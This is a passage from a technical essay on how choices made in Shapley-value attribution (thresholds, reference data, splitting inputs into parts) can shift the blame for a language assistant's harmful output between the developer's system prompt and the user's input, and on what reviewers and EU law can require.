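Heskes and colleagues argue that analysts can use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry. They treat all orders as equally likely and put the causal knowledge into the value function, which measures what the model would predict if someone set the present features to their actual values. They tested this on a model of bicycle rentals, using an October day and a December day that were both about 13 °C. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, while their symmetric values divided it between season and temperature. They accept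 that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time. Under their proposal, a developer with a stake in the result could not choose the order but could still choose the causal assumptions.

The symmetry axiom by itself also rules out less than its defenders suggest, because it applies only to interchangeable inputs, and no two of the assistant's inputs are interchangeable. Giving the system prompt a share of 0.10 therefore does not violate symmetry in this game. The three proportional rules satisfy symmetry in every game, and one of them gives the prompt 0.30. Deriving 0.40 from the axioms also requires linearity, so anyone who wants to exclude the other rules must defend linearity too.

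Whether or not one accepts the axioms, the Shapley value is convenient for a reviewer who has to fix one rule in advance, because it requires no causal assumptions. However, it cannot distinguish the fair admissions model from the unfair one, and it makes sex look less important in the income model.

An unequal rule can also be safe from manipulation if someone other than the developer sets the question. A regulator might ask whether gender affects admission once we know the department. Answering this requires adding department before gender, so the university can't choose the order. If the university picks the same order after seeing the results, the regulator can't tell whether it did so to answer that question or to keep gender out of the attribution.

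## Choices made before the division: absent inputs, reference points and how the input is cut up

Suppose a regulator requires every developer to report the Shapley value. The developer can no longer choose an order of arrival or a system of sharing weights, but someone still has to produce the coalition values that go into the formula. In the running example, the analyst had to decide which number to explain, what happens to an input when it is "absent", and where one input ends and the next begins. Different decisions can produce different games, and the uniqueness theorem singles out one allocation only once the game is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that such decisions lead to very different attributions, which makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

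### Which number to explain

The running example divides the probability of the harmful answer. A safety team might care only whether the answer appears often enough to matter. A coalition is then worth 1 if the answer's probability reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. The table gives the Shapley values for four thresholds.

| Threshold | D | U | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
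| 15% | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 85% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a threshold of 15 percent, the user's message is enough when combined with either the system prompt or the document, so the game is the three-party parliament with the message as the large party. At 85 percent, all three inputs are necessary, so the document gets as much blame as the system prompt, even though the document never adds more than 0.10 to the probability. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 15 percent cuts the system prompt's share of the blame from one half to one sixth, even though the lower threshold looks stricter.

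Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study this problem in the models that banks use to predict default. These models add up their features to get a score, then convert it into a probability. The bank can use the probability to estimate losses, or apply a cut-off to accept or reject an applicant. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent, have an average of zero, and have standard deviations of 2 and 1. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.2, the shares of the score are 1 and 1.2, so x₂ ranks first. Kumar and Chandran's formulas for a probit model give shares of the probability of about 0.27 and 0.22, so x₁ ranks first. The ranking changes because x₁ varies more, so learning its value removes more of the uncertainty about the score.

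A feature's share can also change sign when the probability is divided instead of the score. If the average score is above zero, a feature slightly below its own average has a negative share of the score but can have a positive share of the probability.

Text allows even more choices. Naudot and colleagues mention scoring each answer by its sentiment instead of by its similarity to the full answer. Neither score measures harm. A similarity score would also give an input credit for setting the answer's topic and wording. This would probably favour a developer, because the user's message usually sets the topic.

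### What "absent" means

A model often cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to substitute a value for it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to do this. The analyst can use a fixed reference value, draw a replacement at random from reference data, or draw one only from cases that match the inputs still present.

Their example of a fixed reference is a model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁x₂, applied to the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, the product stays 0 unless both numbers change to 1, so each gets 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first number is already at its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The total is 1 with either reference.

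Zero is a common reference point, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that its meaning can be arbitrary. If a dataset codes women as 0 and men as 1, gender gets a share of zero for every woman. If the codes are reversed, it gets a share of zero for every man instead. For text, the analyst needs a whole reference text, as in *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of financial language.

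Standard quality checks may not reveal how the choice of reference affects an attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks that predict physical processes, and compares a reference of zero with the average of each sample. The choice made no meaningful difference to faithfulness scores, which measure how well an attribution reflects the model. Yet the two attributions for one sample from a fluid-flow problem had "grave differences".

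The other two methods can disagree even when they use the same data. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

where both variables have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is ρ. Under random replacement, the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂/2 − ρ/2. Under conditional replacement, it is larger by

(ρ/2) × (x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂²)

and the share of x₂ is smaller by the same amount. The table works this out for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9.

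| | Random replacement | Conditional replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value with neither input | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value with x₁ only | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Value with x₂ only | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Value with both | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 1.55 | −0.25 |

Both columns divide the same total, 4.1. Under conditional replacement, once we know that x₁ is 2, we expect x₂ to be about 1.8 and the output to be about 7.4. Learning that x₂ is only 1 lowers the expected output to 5, so x₂ receives a negative contribution. Under random replacement, the marginal contributions of x₂ are 0.1 and 3.0, so its share is positive in every order of arrival, but it becomes negative when the meaning of "absent" changes to conditional replacement.

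Both methods are defensible, but each has a drawback. Random replacement can create combinations that never occur, such as a retrieved document that has nothing to do with the user's message. Conditional replacement avoids these, but it can give a share of the attribution to an input the model ignores. For example, if harmful requests mostly arrive at night, the timestamp helps to predict the message and can receive a share. The rule that a null input gets nothing still holds, but the timestamp is no longer a null input in the game that conditional replacement defines.

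Il Idrissi and colleagues object that the conditional shares barely resemble the model's formula. They prefer a more recent value function that also accounts for the correlation and gives x₁ the share x₁ + x₁x₂/2. In the example, the shares become 3 and 2, which sum to the whole output of 5 instead of its excess over the average.

### A system prompt that is never absent

For the assistant, the choice of reference data can give the system prompt an attribution of zero. SHAP normally replaces removed inputs with values drawn from a sample of existing data, and the obvious sample for a deployed assistant is its own past conversations. These all begin with the same system prompt, so when the analyst removes D, the replacement is an identical copy of D.

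The system prompt's marginal contribution to every coalition is then zero, so its share is zero in every allocation in the Weber and Harsanyi sets. Suppose typical messages and documents affect the assistant no more than missing ones do. The starting value is then 0.10, the total to divide is 0.80, and the Shapley values are 0 for D, 0.75 for U and 0.05 for R. When "absent" meant deleted, no order of arrival gave D a share below 0.10.

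This attribution correctly explains why the conversation went worse than others in the same deployment. The system prompt cannot account for that difference, because all the conversations share it. But a reviewer who wants to know whether the prompt contributed to the harm needs to compare the conversation with ones that lack the prompt.

An analyst can reach the same result for practical reasons. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains predictions that a language model makes from a list of facts about a case, and it keeps the instruction in every coalition so that the model always receives a valid prompt. The same design would keep the assistant's system prompt in every coalition. A fixed reference that replaces the current prompt with last month's version would also leave the prompt's flaw in place if both versions have it.

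*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices matter to the people who read attributions. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they treat absent features, using five datasets on financial and medical risk. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, no version reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. With conditional replacement, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58 percent higher than with no explanation. The participants were judging cases, not auditing the models, but the result gives little reason to expect that readers will notice when an attribution uses an unsuitable reference point.

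### Cutting one input into several

The running example treats the user's message as one input, but an analyst could divide it into sentences or words. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Shapley values to give credit to pieces of a model's answer, and tries tokens, phrases and sentences as the pieces. It treats the choice as a setting, where smaller pieces give more detail but require more computation.

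Suppose the analyst cuts the message into k parts that have an effect only when all of them are present. The 0.60 that the system prompt and the message produce together then belongs to a coalition of k + 1 inputs, and the Shapley value splits it equally among them. The system prompt's share becomes

0.10 + 0.60/(k + 1)

| Parts of the message | D | All parts together | Each part | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
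| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Cutting the message into five parts lowers the system prompt's share from 0.40 to 0.20, although the assistant, the conversation and the allocation rule stay the same. The shares equal those of a weighted Shapley value that gives the message a weight of k and every other input a weight of 1. The developer therefore regains some of the choice that the regulator tried to remove.

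The system prompt's range in the Weber set is still 0.10 to 0.70, because it adds 0.10 when any part of the message is missing and 0.70 when the message is complete. A critic can instead raise the system prompt's combined share to 0.60 by cutting it into five parts that act only together.

Cutting the message into two or more parts has a drawback for the developer, because the system prompt then has the largest share of any single input, whereas the uncut message ranked above it. To look better, the developer has to report the parts' combined share or hope that readers look at the prompt's percentage and ignore the ranking.

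The effect of splitting the message also depends on how its halves combine. If either half is enough to produce the full 0.60 with the system prompt, the prompt gets two thirds of that 0.60 and its total share rises to 0.50. If each half independently adds 0.30 with the prompt, the prompt's total share stays at 0.40.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, analyse the same arithmetic in markets for training data, where a seller can register under several names. If two sellers' datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, each seller gets 1/2. If one seller splits a dataset between two names and the buyer needs all three pieces, that seller's total rises to 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and prevent sellers from gaining by splitting. A developer trying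 to reduce its share of the blame would split someone else's input instead of its own.

Their remedy groups pieces that appear to belong together and calculates shares for the groups. In tests with duplicated and nearly duplicated data, this reduced the average payment to a cheating seller from 1.74 times the honest amount to 0.96 times. When the pieces are all different, similarity does not help, and the buyer needs other evidence of who owns them. Ownership is easier to establish in the assistant's case, because a log records which text came from the user.

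Another remedy is the Owen value, which divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. If the five parts of the message form one group, the system prompt's share returns to 0.40. But the analyst still has to choose the groups, and merging inputs can hide their individual shares. If the analyst treats the system prompt and the message as one input, that input gets 0.85 and the attribution no longer separates the developer's words from the user's.

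A developer can also have honest reasons to merge parts of the input. *TabSHAP* removes each whole field at once because deleting one token from "Age: 50" could leave "Age: 0", and the model's output might then change because of the strange number instead of the missing age.

### Regrouping the values of an input

An analyst can keep the same inputs but change how one of them is recorded, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, by Hwang, Bell and colleagues, tests this on census data from Virginia. It uses XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 in a dataset of 46,144 people, and whether a person has public health insurance in another of 25,524.

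For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers kept the model fixed, divided the ages into 12 bands of equal width and represented each band by its median age. The SHAP value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

In other experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. The researchers trained a new model for each set of bands, so these larger shifts are weaker evidence about what a developer can do to the explanation of an existing model. A shift of 20 places is presumably possible with only eight features because each category of a feature, such as each occupation, has its own column.

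Hwang and colleagues then looked for groupings that would make a sensitive feature seem unimportant without retraining the model. On the insurance data, merging the categories "White" and "Black" brought race's importance close to zero. For 98 percent of people, the new explanation still added up to the model's original decision. When they searched for age bands that pushed age down the ranking, the explanations still matched at least 88 percent of decisions.

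In this scenario, the developer only prepares the data, while the auditor can query the model and calculates the SHAP values without the developer's help. A reviewer who runs the attribution independently is therefore still exposed to this choice.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, adds a comparison with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases. Both methods rely on random sampling, so Patel first measured how much their results change when only the random seed changes. The test used an income model trained on 1994 US census data, with 120 people and six ways of grouping age.

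SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its sampling noise under all six groupings, with a typical change between 2.4 and 59 times the noise. LIME's did so under only two, both with three age bands. LIME was several times noisier than SHAP, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this result does not make it the safer choice. Part of SHAP's larger response may also come from efficiency, because its attributions must together account for any change in the model's output.

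Grouping barely changed the overall ranking of features. The top three were typically the same before and after, and the median rank correlation was never below 0.979. These results are much less alarming than Hwang and colleagues', but Patel fixed the groupings in advance and reports what happens to a typical person. A developer who needs to explain one decision can search for a grouping that makes the attribution look harmless.

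Patel also proves that, for the SHAP estimator in the study, grouping the ages is equivalent to giving the original model an altered person and altered reference data. Predicted classes changed for at most 5.8 percent of people, but for 45 to 94 percent, the SHAP value of age changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Checking that the predictions still agree is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation has changed.

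Other researchers have shown that developers can also mislead explainers by altering the model or the reference data.

### What the impossibility theorems show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that attribution methods that are linear and complete, such as SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about how a model behaves. Complete here means efficient with the average output as the starting value. The result holds for any reasonably flexible class of models, such as neural networks. The paper is sometimes read as a proof that attributions are worthless, but its theorems are limited to these methods and questions.

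Suppose a model whose only input is income gives an applicant a score of 0.9, and its average score is 0.5. Completeness requires income's share to be the whole difference, 0.4. A reader can't tell from this share whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score, because models of both kinds can give this applicant 0.9 and have an average of 0.5.

The theorems also apply to any other allocation rule that fixes its order probabilities in advance and uses random replacement, because every such rule is complete and linear.

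The theorems do not show that an attribution divides the output wrongly, or that it fails for every model. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is not quite right, because SHAP satisfies both requirements. The failure is in the inference that people draw from its shares. A reviewer can still answer a specific question directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the question is stated, running the model repeatedly can work better than attribution. For example, two of the coalition values show that deleting the system prompt would have helped, with a drop of 0.70.

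*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features carry overlapping information, because equally accurate models can then rank those features differently. This matters to someone choosing among models, but a reviewer usually has one deployed model to examine.

### Whether these choices offer more room than the allocation

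The next table shows how much each choice can change the system prompt's percentage of the total in the running example. Every row after the first uses the Shapley value as the allocation.

| Choice | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of arrival | 11% | 78% |
| Threshold for counting the answer | 17% | 50% |
| Number of parts in the message or the prompt | just above 11% | just below 78% |
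| What replaces an absent input | 0% | 100% |

The last row reaches 100 percent if a critic keeps the message and the document in every coalition. The system prompt is then the only input that varies, so it gets all of the total, which falls to 0.70.

Choosing how to cut up the input gives the developer no more room to shape the attribution than choosing an order of arrival does, and choosing the threshold gives less in this example. Choosing what "absent" means gives more, because a new reference changes the marginal contributions themselves, while an order only selects among those already in the game. As Il Idrissi and colleagues point out, no allocation can correct a badly chosen value function.

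The choice between deleting absent inputs and replacing them matters most when the developer is most clearly at fault, as with a system prompt that tells the assistant to give the harmful answer. Suppose the answer never appears without this prompt and appears with probability 0.90 whenever the prompt is present. If "absent" means deleted, the prompt's share is 0.90 whatever order the inputs are added in. If the replacements come from the deployment's own conversations, which all contain the prompt, the starting value is 0.90 and every input gets a share of zero.

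## How much of a real model's output is open to division

Within the Weber set, a developer can move credit only between inputs that interact. In the running example, interactions account for 0.70 of the 0.90, or 78 percent, but we invented that example. Researchers have measured interactions in trained models, including language models, and the amounts vary widely.

### A model of phone prices

In the variance game that Delbianco and Tohmé use, a coalition is worth the variance of the predictions when only its inputs vary and all others stay at their averages. For each input they report a stability band, which is the range of its share over the core (the efficient allocations that give every coalition at least its own value). Their phone-price game is convex, so the band of input i is also its range in the Weber set, which runs from

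v(i) to v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except i)

The table gives percentages of the variance.

| Characteristic | On its own | Shapley value | SHAP summary | LIME summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer ratings | 30.0 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| Storage | 16.0 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Battery capacity | 5.9 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Main camera | 4.5 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Front camera | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

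The first column adds up to 56.5 percent. The other 43.5 percent belongs to pairs of characteristics and is open to division. The largest part, 18.6 percent, belongs to the pair of ratings and storage, followed by ratings and battery with 12.0 percent.

The usual way to describe a whole model is the SHAP summary, which averages the absolute SHAP values over all cases and rescales them to sum to one. It gives the main camera 12.6 percent, but no allocation in the core gives the camera more than 8.9 percent. It also gives ratings, storage and battery together about 5 percentage points less than the share of the variance they generate by themselves.

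Game theorists call such a complaint an objection. One player has an objection against another if the first belongs to a coalition, without the second, that could divide its own value so that every member gains. The objection is justified if the second player has no coalition, without the first, that could match those offers and leave its remaining members no worse off. Ratings have a justified objection against the main camera. Since the game is convex, the SHAP summary also lies outside the Weber set, so no probabilities over the orders can produce it. The objection does not show an error in the SHAP values, however, because the summary was designed for a different question from how to divide the variance.

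The 43.5 percent also depends on which quantity we explain. The regression has no interactions, and pairs of characteristics have nonzero dividends only because their contributions rise and fall together across phones. If we instead explain the prediction for a single phone and replace absent characteristics with their averages, the Weber set is a single point, so none of the prediction is open to division.

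### A sales forecaster with an empty core

The sales forecaster Delbianco and Tohmé studied predicts the size of retail orders from fifteen inputs, including price, cost, profit margin and store. It combines 300 small decision trees, which can represent interactions between inputs that a linear regression cannot.

The interactions are very large. Ignoring signs, the dividends of pairs sum to 3.55 times the total variance, those of three inputs to 3.70 times, those of four to 3.00 times and those of five to 1.99 times. Positive and negative dividends mostly cancel, so all the dividends together still sum to the total variance. Many of the negative ones probably arise because price, cost and margin are linearly dependent, so the model can get the same information from any two of them.

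The core of this game is empty, so every efficient allocation gives some coalition less than its value. The paper therefore calculates its bands over the least core, the set of allocations that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. Even there, some coalition is short by 61 percent of the total variance. The paper also reports the nucleolus, the single allocation that minimizes the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on.

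The nucleolus and the Shapley value differ by up to 0.19 of the total. The nucleolus gives margin a share of −0.197 and unit cost a share of 0.434, while the Shapley value gives them −0.011 and 0.322. The Shapley value falls outside the least-core band for six of the fifteen inputs. In the phone model the two allocations are identical. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that they must be when only single inputs and pairs have dividends, so an analyst learns nothing from the two rules agreeing on such a game.

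A band can be much narrower than the range a developer could exploit, because the Weber set also includes allocations that give some coalitions less than they produce on their own. For example, when either of two retrieved documents is enough to produce the harmful answer, the least core contains only the equal split, while the Weber set contains every split.

The sales forecaster shows the same gap. If each of the fifteen inputs is given the share it would get by arriving first, the shares add up to 2.39 times the total. The upper ends of the fifteen bands add up to only 1.43 times the total, so at least some inputs can get a share far above the upper end of their band under some order of arrival.

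This forecaster is an extreme case and a poor model. On orders it had not seen, it predicted slightly worse than a constant guess, so some of its interactions may be noise learned from the training data.

Other tabular models seem simpler. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute for the Shapley value that takes less computation. For each input, their rule averages its value on its own and the drop in value when only that input is removed. It then splits whatever remains equally among the inputs for which either number is non-zero. This needs 2n + 2 coalition values for n inputs, or 42 for twenty. The rule gives the Shapley value when no coalition of three or more inputs has a non-zero dividend, as in the running example. In neural networks and tree-based models of California house prices, its results were close to exact SHAP values.

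That agreement suggests that larger coalitions had little net effect on the shares in those models. The developer could still have considerable freedom to choose the shares, because pairs alone can produce a wide Weber range, as they do for the assistant, and the two rules would also agree if large dividends canceled each other.

### Estimating dividends without running every coalition

A thousand-word prompt has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions of words, so testing them all would take about 10³⁰¹ runs of the model. The Shapley value is an average, so an analyst can estimate it by sampling orders of the words. This doesn't solve the problem for dividends, because each one belongs to a particular coalition and the analyst does not know in advance which coalitions matter.

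One solution is to estimate the dividends by regression. The analyst runs a random sample of coalitions and fits dividends to their values, with a penalty that sets most dividends to zero. Delbianco and Tohmé tested this on the sales forecaster, where they knew the exact answer. A fit with interactions among up to three inputs kept 498 dividends and recovered the nucleolus to within 0.02. A fit limited to pairwise interactions explained about 90 percent of the variation in coalition values left out of the fitting, but still missed the nucleolus by about 0.18.

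Another fit required all the interaction dividends to be non-negative, which guarantees a convex game. It dropped every interaction and explained only 32 percent of the variation. Its allocation passed the stability test for the fitted game, but in the real game it left one coalition short by 0.72 of the total. A reviewer who saw only the fitted game would conclude that the inputs did not interact.

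Regression becomes impractical when the list of candidates is too long. A thousand inputs form about half a million pairs and eight trillion groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing them by using a Fourier transform, which writes the value of a coalition S as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

The sum runs over every set T of inputs. The coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of T's members and subtracted if it contains an odd number. The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large and finds them in three steps.

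1. It chooses which inputs to mask in such a way that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups, and the runs reveal only the sum for each group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain inputs switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its members, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the members. An error-correcting code makes the pattern readable when the measurements are noisy.
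3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the groups, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, and continues until it finds no more.

For a thousand inputs this takes about 43,000 runs. A simple formula then converts the coefficients into dividends:

d(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains S.

Computing dividends from Fourier coefficients reduces the effect of noise. The dividend of k inputs adds and subtracts 2ᵏ coalition values, and their errors accumulate. If an analyst estimates each probability from a hundred sampled answers, with a typical error of 0.05, the typical error of a dividend is 0.10 for a pair of inputs, 0.28 for five and 1.6 for ten, which is larger than any probability. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also warns that a little noise in the output can greatly change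 the estimated interactions, especially those among many inputs. Small errors stay small in the Fourier coefficients, and discarding the coefficients close to zero removes much of the noise before converting the rest to dividends.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a language model has a large Fourier coefficient for a set of inputs, it usually has large ones for the subsets with one member fewer. In two tasks this held for more than 80 percent of the subsets they checked. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so *ProxySPEX* trains a collection of trees to imitate the model on randomly masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. The paper uses at most 8n log₂ n runs for n inputs, which would be about 690 for twenty inputs.

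### Interactions measured in language models

Kang and colleagues applied their method to three tasks. A small model, DistilBERT, judged whether film reviews were positive. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions that require arithmetic or sorting over a paragraph (DROP) and questions that require combining several articles (HotpotQA). The inputs were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. For the reviews, a coalition's value was the model's score for "positive". For the questions, it measured how readily the model would produce its original answer.

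The last two columns give the proportion of variation across randomly masked inputs that each kind of explanation reproduces. The additive explanation gives each input one fixed effect and allows no interactions.

| Task and length | Coefficients found | With interactions | Best additive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
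| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For short HotpotQA inputs, about 60 percent of the variation comes from interactions, compared with 16 percent for short reviews. Interactions matter more when the model has to combine separate pieces of text. These percentages describe inputs with about half their parts missing, so they don't measure how much of the final output a developer could reassign. The figures for long inputs may also be low partly because the method missed some interactions.

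Most of the coefficients involve fewer than five inputs. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction linked the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

Another example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed most of this error to the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. An attribution with one number per word has to split that joint effect among the four words.

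Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works more directly with Harsanyi dividends. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose ten words from each prompt, ran open models from families including Qwen, Llama and Gemma on all 1,024 coalitions of those words, and explained the log-odds of the next token. A prompt typically yields 50 to 150 of about two thousand possible interactions. Pairs of the more advanced models shared many interactions, mostly among few words, and these accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the combined net effect. Interactions found in only one model of a pair outnumbered the shared ones, but their positive and negative effects largely cancelled.

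The group's lists are short partly because they allow two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction, like a dividend, takes effect when all its inputs are present, and an OR interaction takes effect when at least one is. If any one of three inputs makes an answer certain, there are seven non-zero dividends but only one OR interaction. The coalition values determine the dividends but not how to split the output between the two kinds of interaction, so the researchers choose the split that makes the list shortest. A short list can still leave a developer plenty of freedom, since each of the three inputs in this example can get any share from 0 to 1 in the Weber set.

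*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on multiple-choice questions and compared 50 open models. The strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduced a model's output for every possible masking. A question with thirteen words has 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions, so 3 percent is still about 490.

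They then made trivial changes to the text around the question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. A measured range of possible shares may therefore apply only to the exact wording tested.

### Harmful outputs that need several parts together

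If a harmful answer appears only when several parts of a prompt are all present, its whole probability is a single dividend. A developer can then assign any of those parts any share, from nothing to the total. Researchers have found that language models often respond to combinations of three or four words or sentences in ordinary tasks. This makes such cases plausible but doesn't establish how common they are among harmful outputs.

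Literature searches found no study that calculates dividends for the probability of a harmful answer from a system prompt, a user's message and a retrieved document. Three studies each cover part of this case.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) treats five components of an AI agent's instructions as players and runs all 32 coalitions. It finds 183 violations of submodularity, cases where a component added more to a larger set of components than to a smaller one. The players in the running example, the system prompt and the user's message, behave in the same way, but the study concerns how well agents perform, not the harm they cause.

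*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) examines the verdicts of four language models on criminal cases. Legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases should matter. By this standard, more than half of the interactions behind the verdicts were unreasonable, even when the verdict was correct. In one case, a model's verdict of assault for one man drew on phrases about what another man had done. When an OR interaction included both relevant and irrelevant phrases, the researchers split its effect equally among the phrases. Unequal weights would change the reported proportion of unreasonable interactions for the same model.

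The closest match is *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which uses 167 pairs of an image and a request that are harmless separately but harmful together. It presents each pair in four versions, replacing the image, the request, both or neither with a harmless substitute. With these four versions, the interaction is

v(both) − v(image only) − v(request only) + v(neither)

which is the pair's dividend if "absent" means replaced by the substitute. The study uses this contrast to find a direction that separates harmful combinations from harmless ones. It notes that a simpler comparison, between the harmful version and all the harmless examples pooled together, would mix the interaction with three fifths of each part's separate effect. The same design could measure how much of the probability of a harmful answer is open to division.

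Existing measurements cannot replace that one, because most of them explain log-odds or similar scores instead of probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −6 with neither of two inputs, and each input adds 4. The inputs do not interact on this scale, and each is credited with 4 whatever order they are added in. The probability of a harmful answer, however, is 0.002 with neither input, 0.12 with either one and 0.88 with both. On this scale the pair has a dividend of about 0.64, and each input's share can be anything from 0.12 to 0.76. A developer could truthfully report that the inputs do not interact in the log-odds, although most of the probability is open to division.

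Random masking is also a poor way to find harm that depends on many parts being present together. If each part is present half the time, all of k parts are present in one run out of 2ᵏ. Under the heaviest sampling in Butler and colleagues, 690 runs would suffice for twenty inputs. About 22 of those runs would contain a given set of five parts, but on average fewer than one would contain a given set of ten. The trees might then be fitted to data with no examples of the harmful answer.

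Testing a few chosen coalitions works better here. For twenty parts, running each part alone, the full prompt with each part removed, and the full and empty prompts takes 42 runs, or 4,200 sampled answers at a hundred per run. Each of the ten necessary parts produces no harm alone, and removing any one of them eliminates the harm, so any of them could get all the blame or none. In other games, an input's Weber range includes at least everything between the harm it adds alone and the harm lost when it is removed from the full set, but it may be wider.

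## What a reviewer can conclude, detect and require

European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, and a feature attribution is one way to provide it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes using certain high-risk AI systems. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention attributions, but a bank could answer a rejected applicant by listing how much of the decision it attributes to income, debts and age.

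BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation of an AI decision should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and respond to it. A correct attribution could fail to do this. In the admissions example, adding department before gender gave gender a share of zero, and a rejected applicant could not tell from that share whether the university had steered women towards the harder department.

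The rules for these systems are not yet fully in force. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

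The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, note that some researchers have proposed attributions and similar methods for complying, because these methods work with any model and don't require the organisation to disclose the model. Article 13 of the draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Bordt and colleagues read this as requiring transparency, but not necessarily explanations of individual outputs.

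These provisions mainly concern decisions about individuals. For language models such as the assistant in the running example, attribution is less established as evidence. Sarpong and Commey call it largely an open problem and list no preferred method. Analysts still have to decide which number to explain and what counts as an input, and each run of a very large model takes a lot of computation. A reviewer of one of the most capable language models should therefore expect to rely mainly on direct tests of its behaviour.

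### When the provider and the reader have opposed interests

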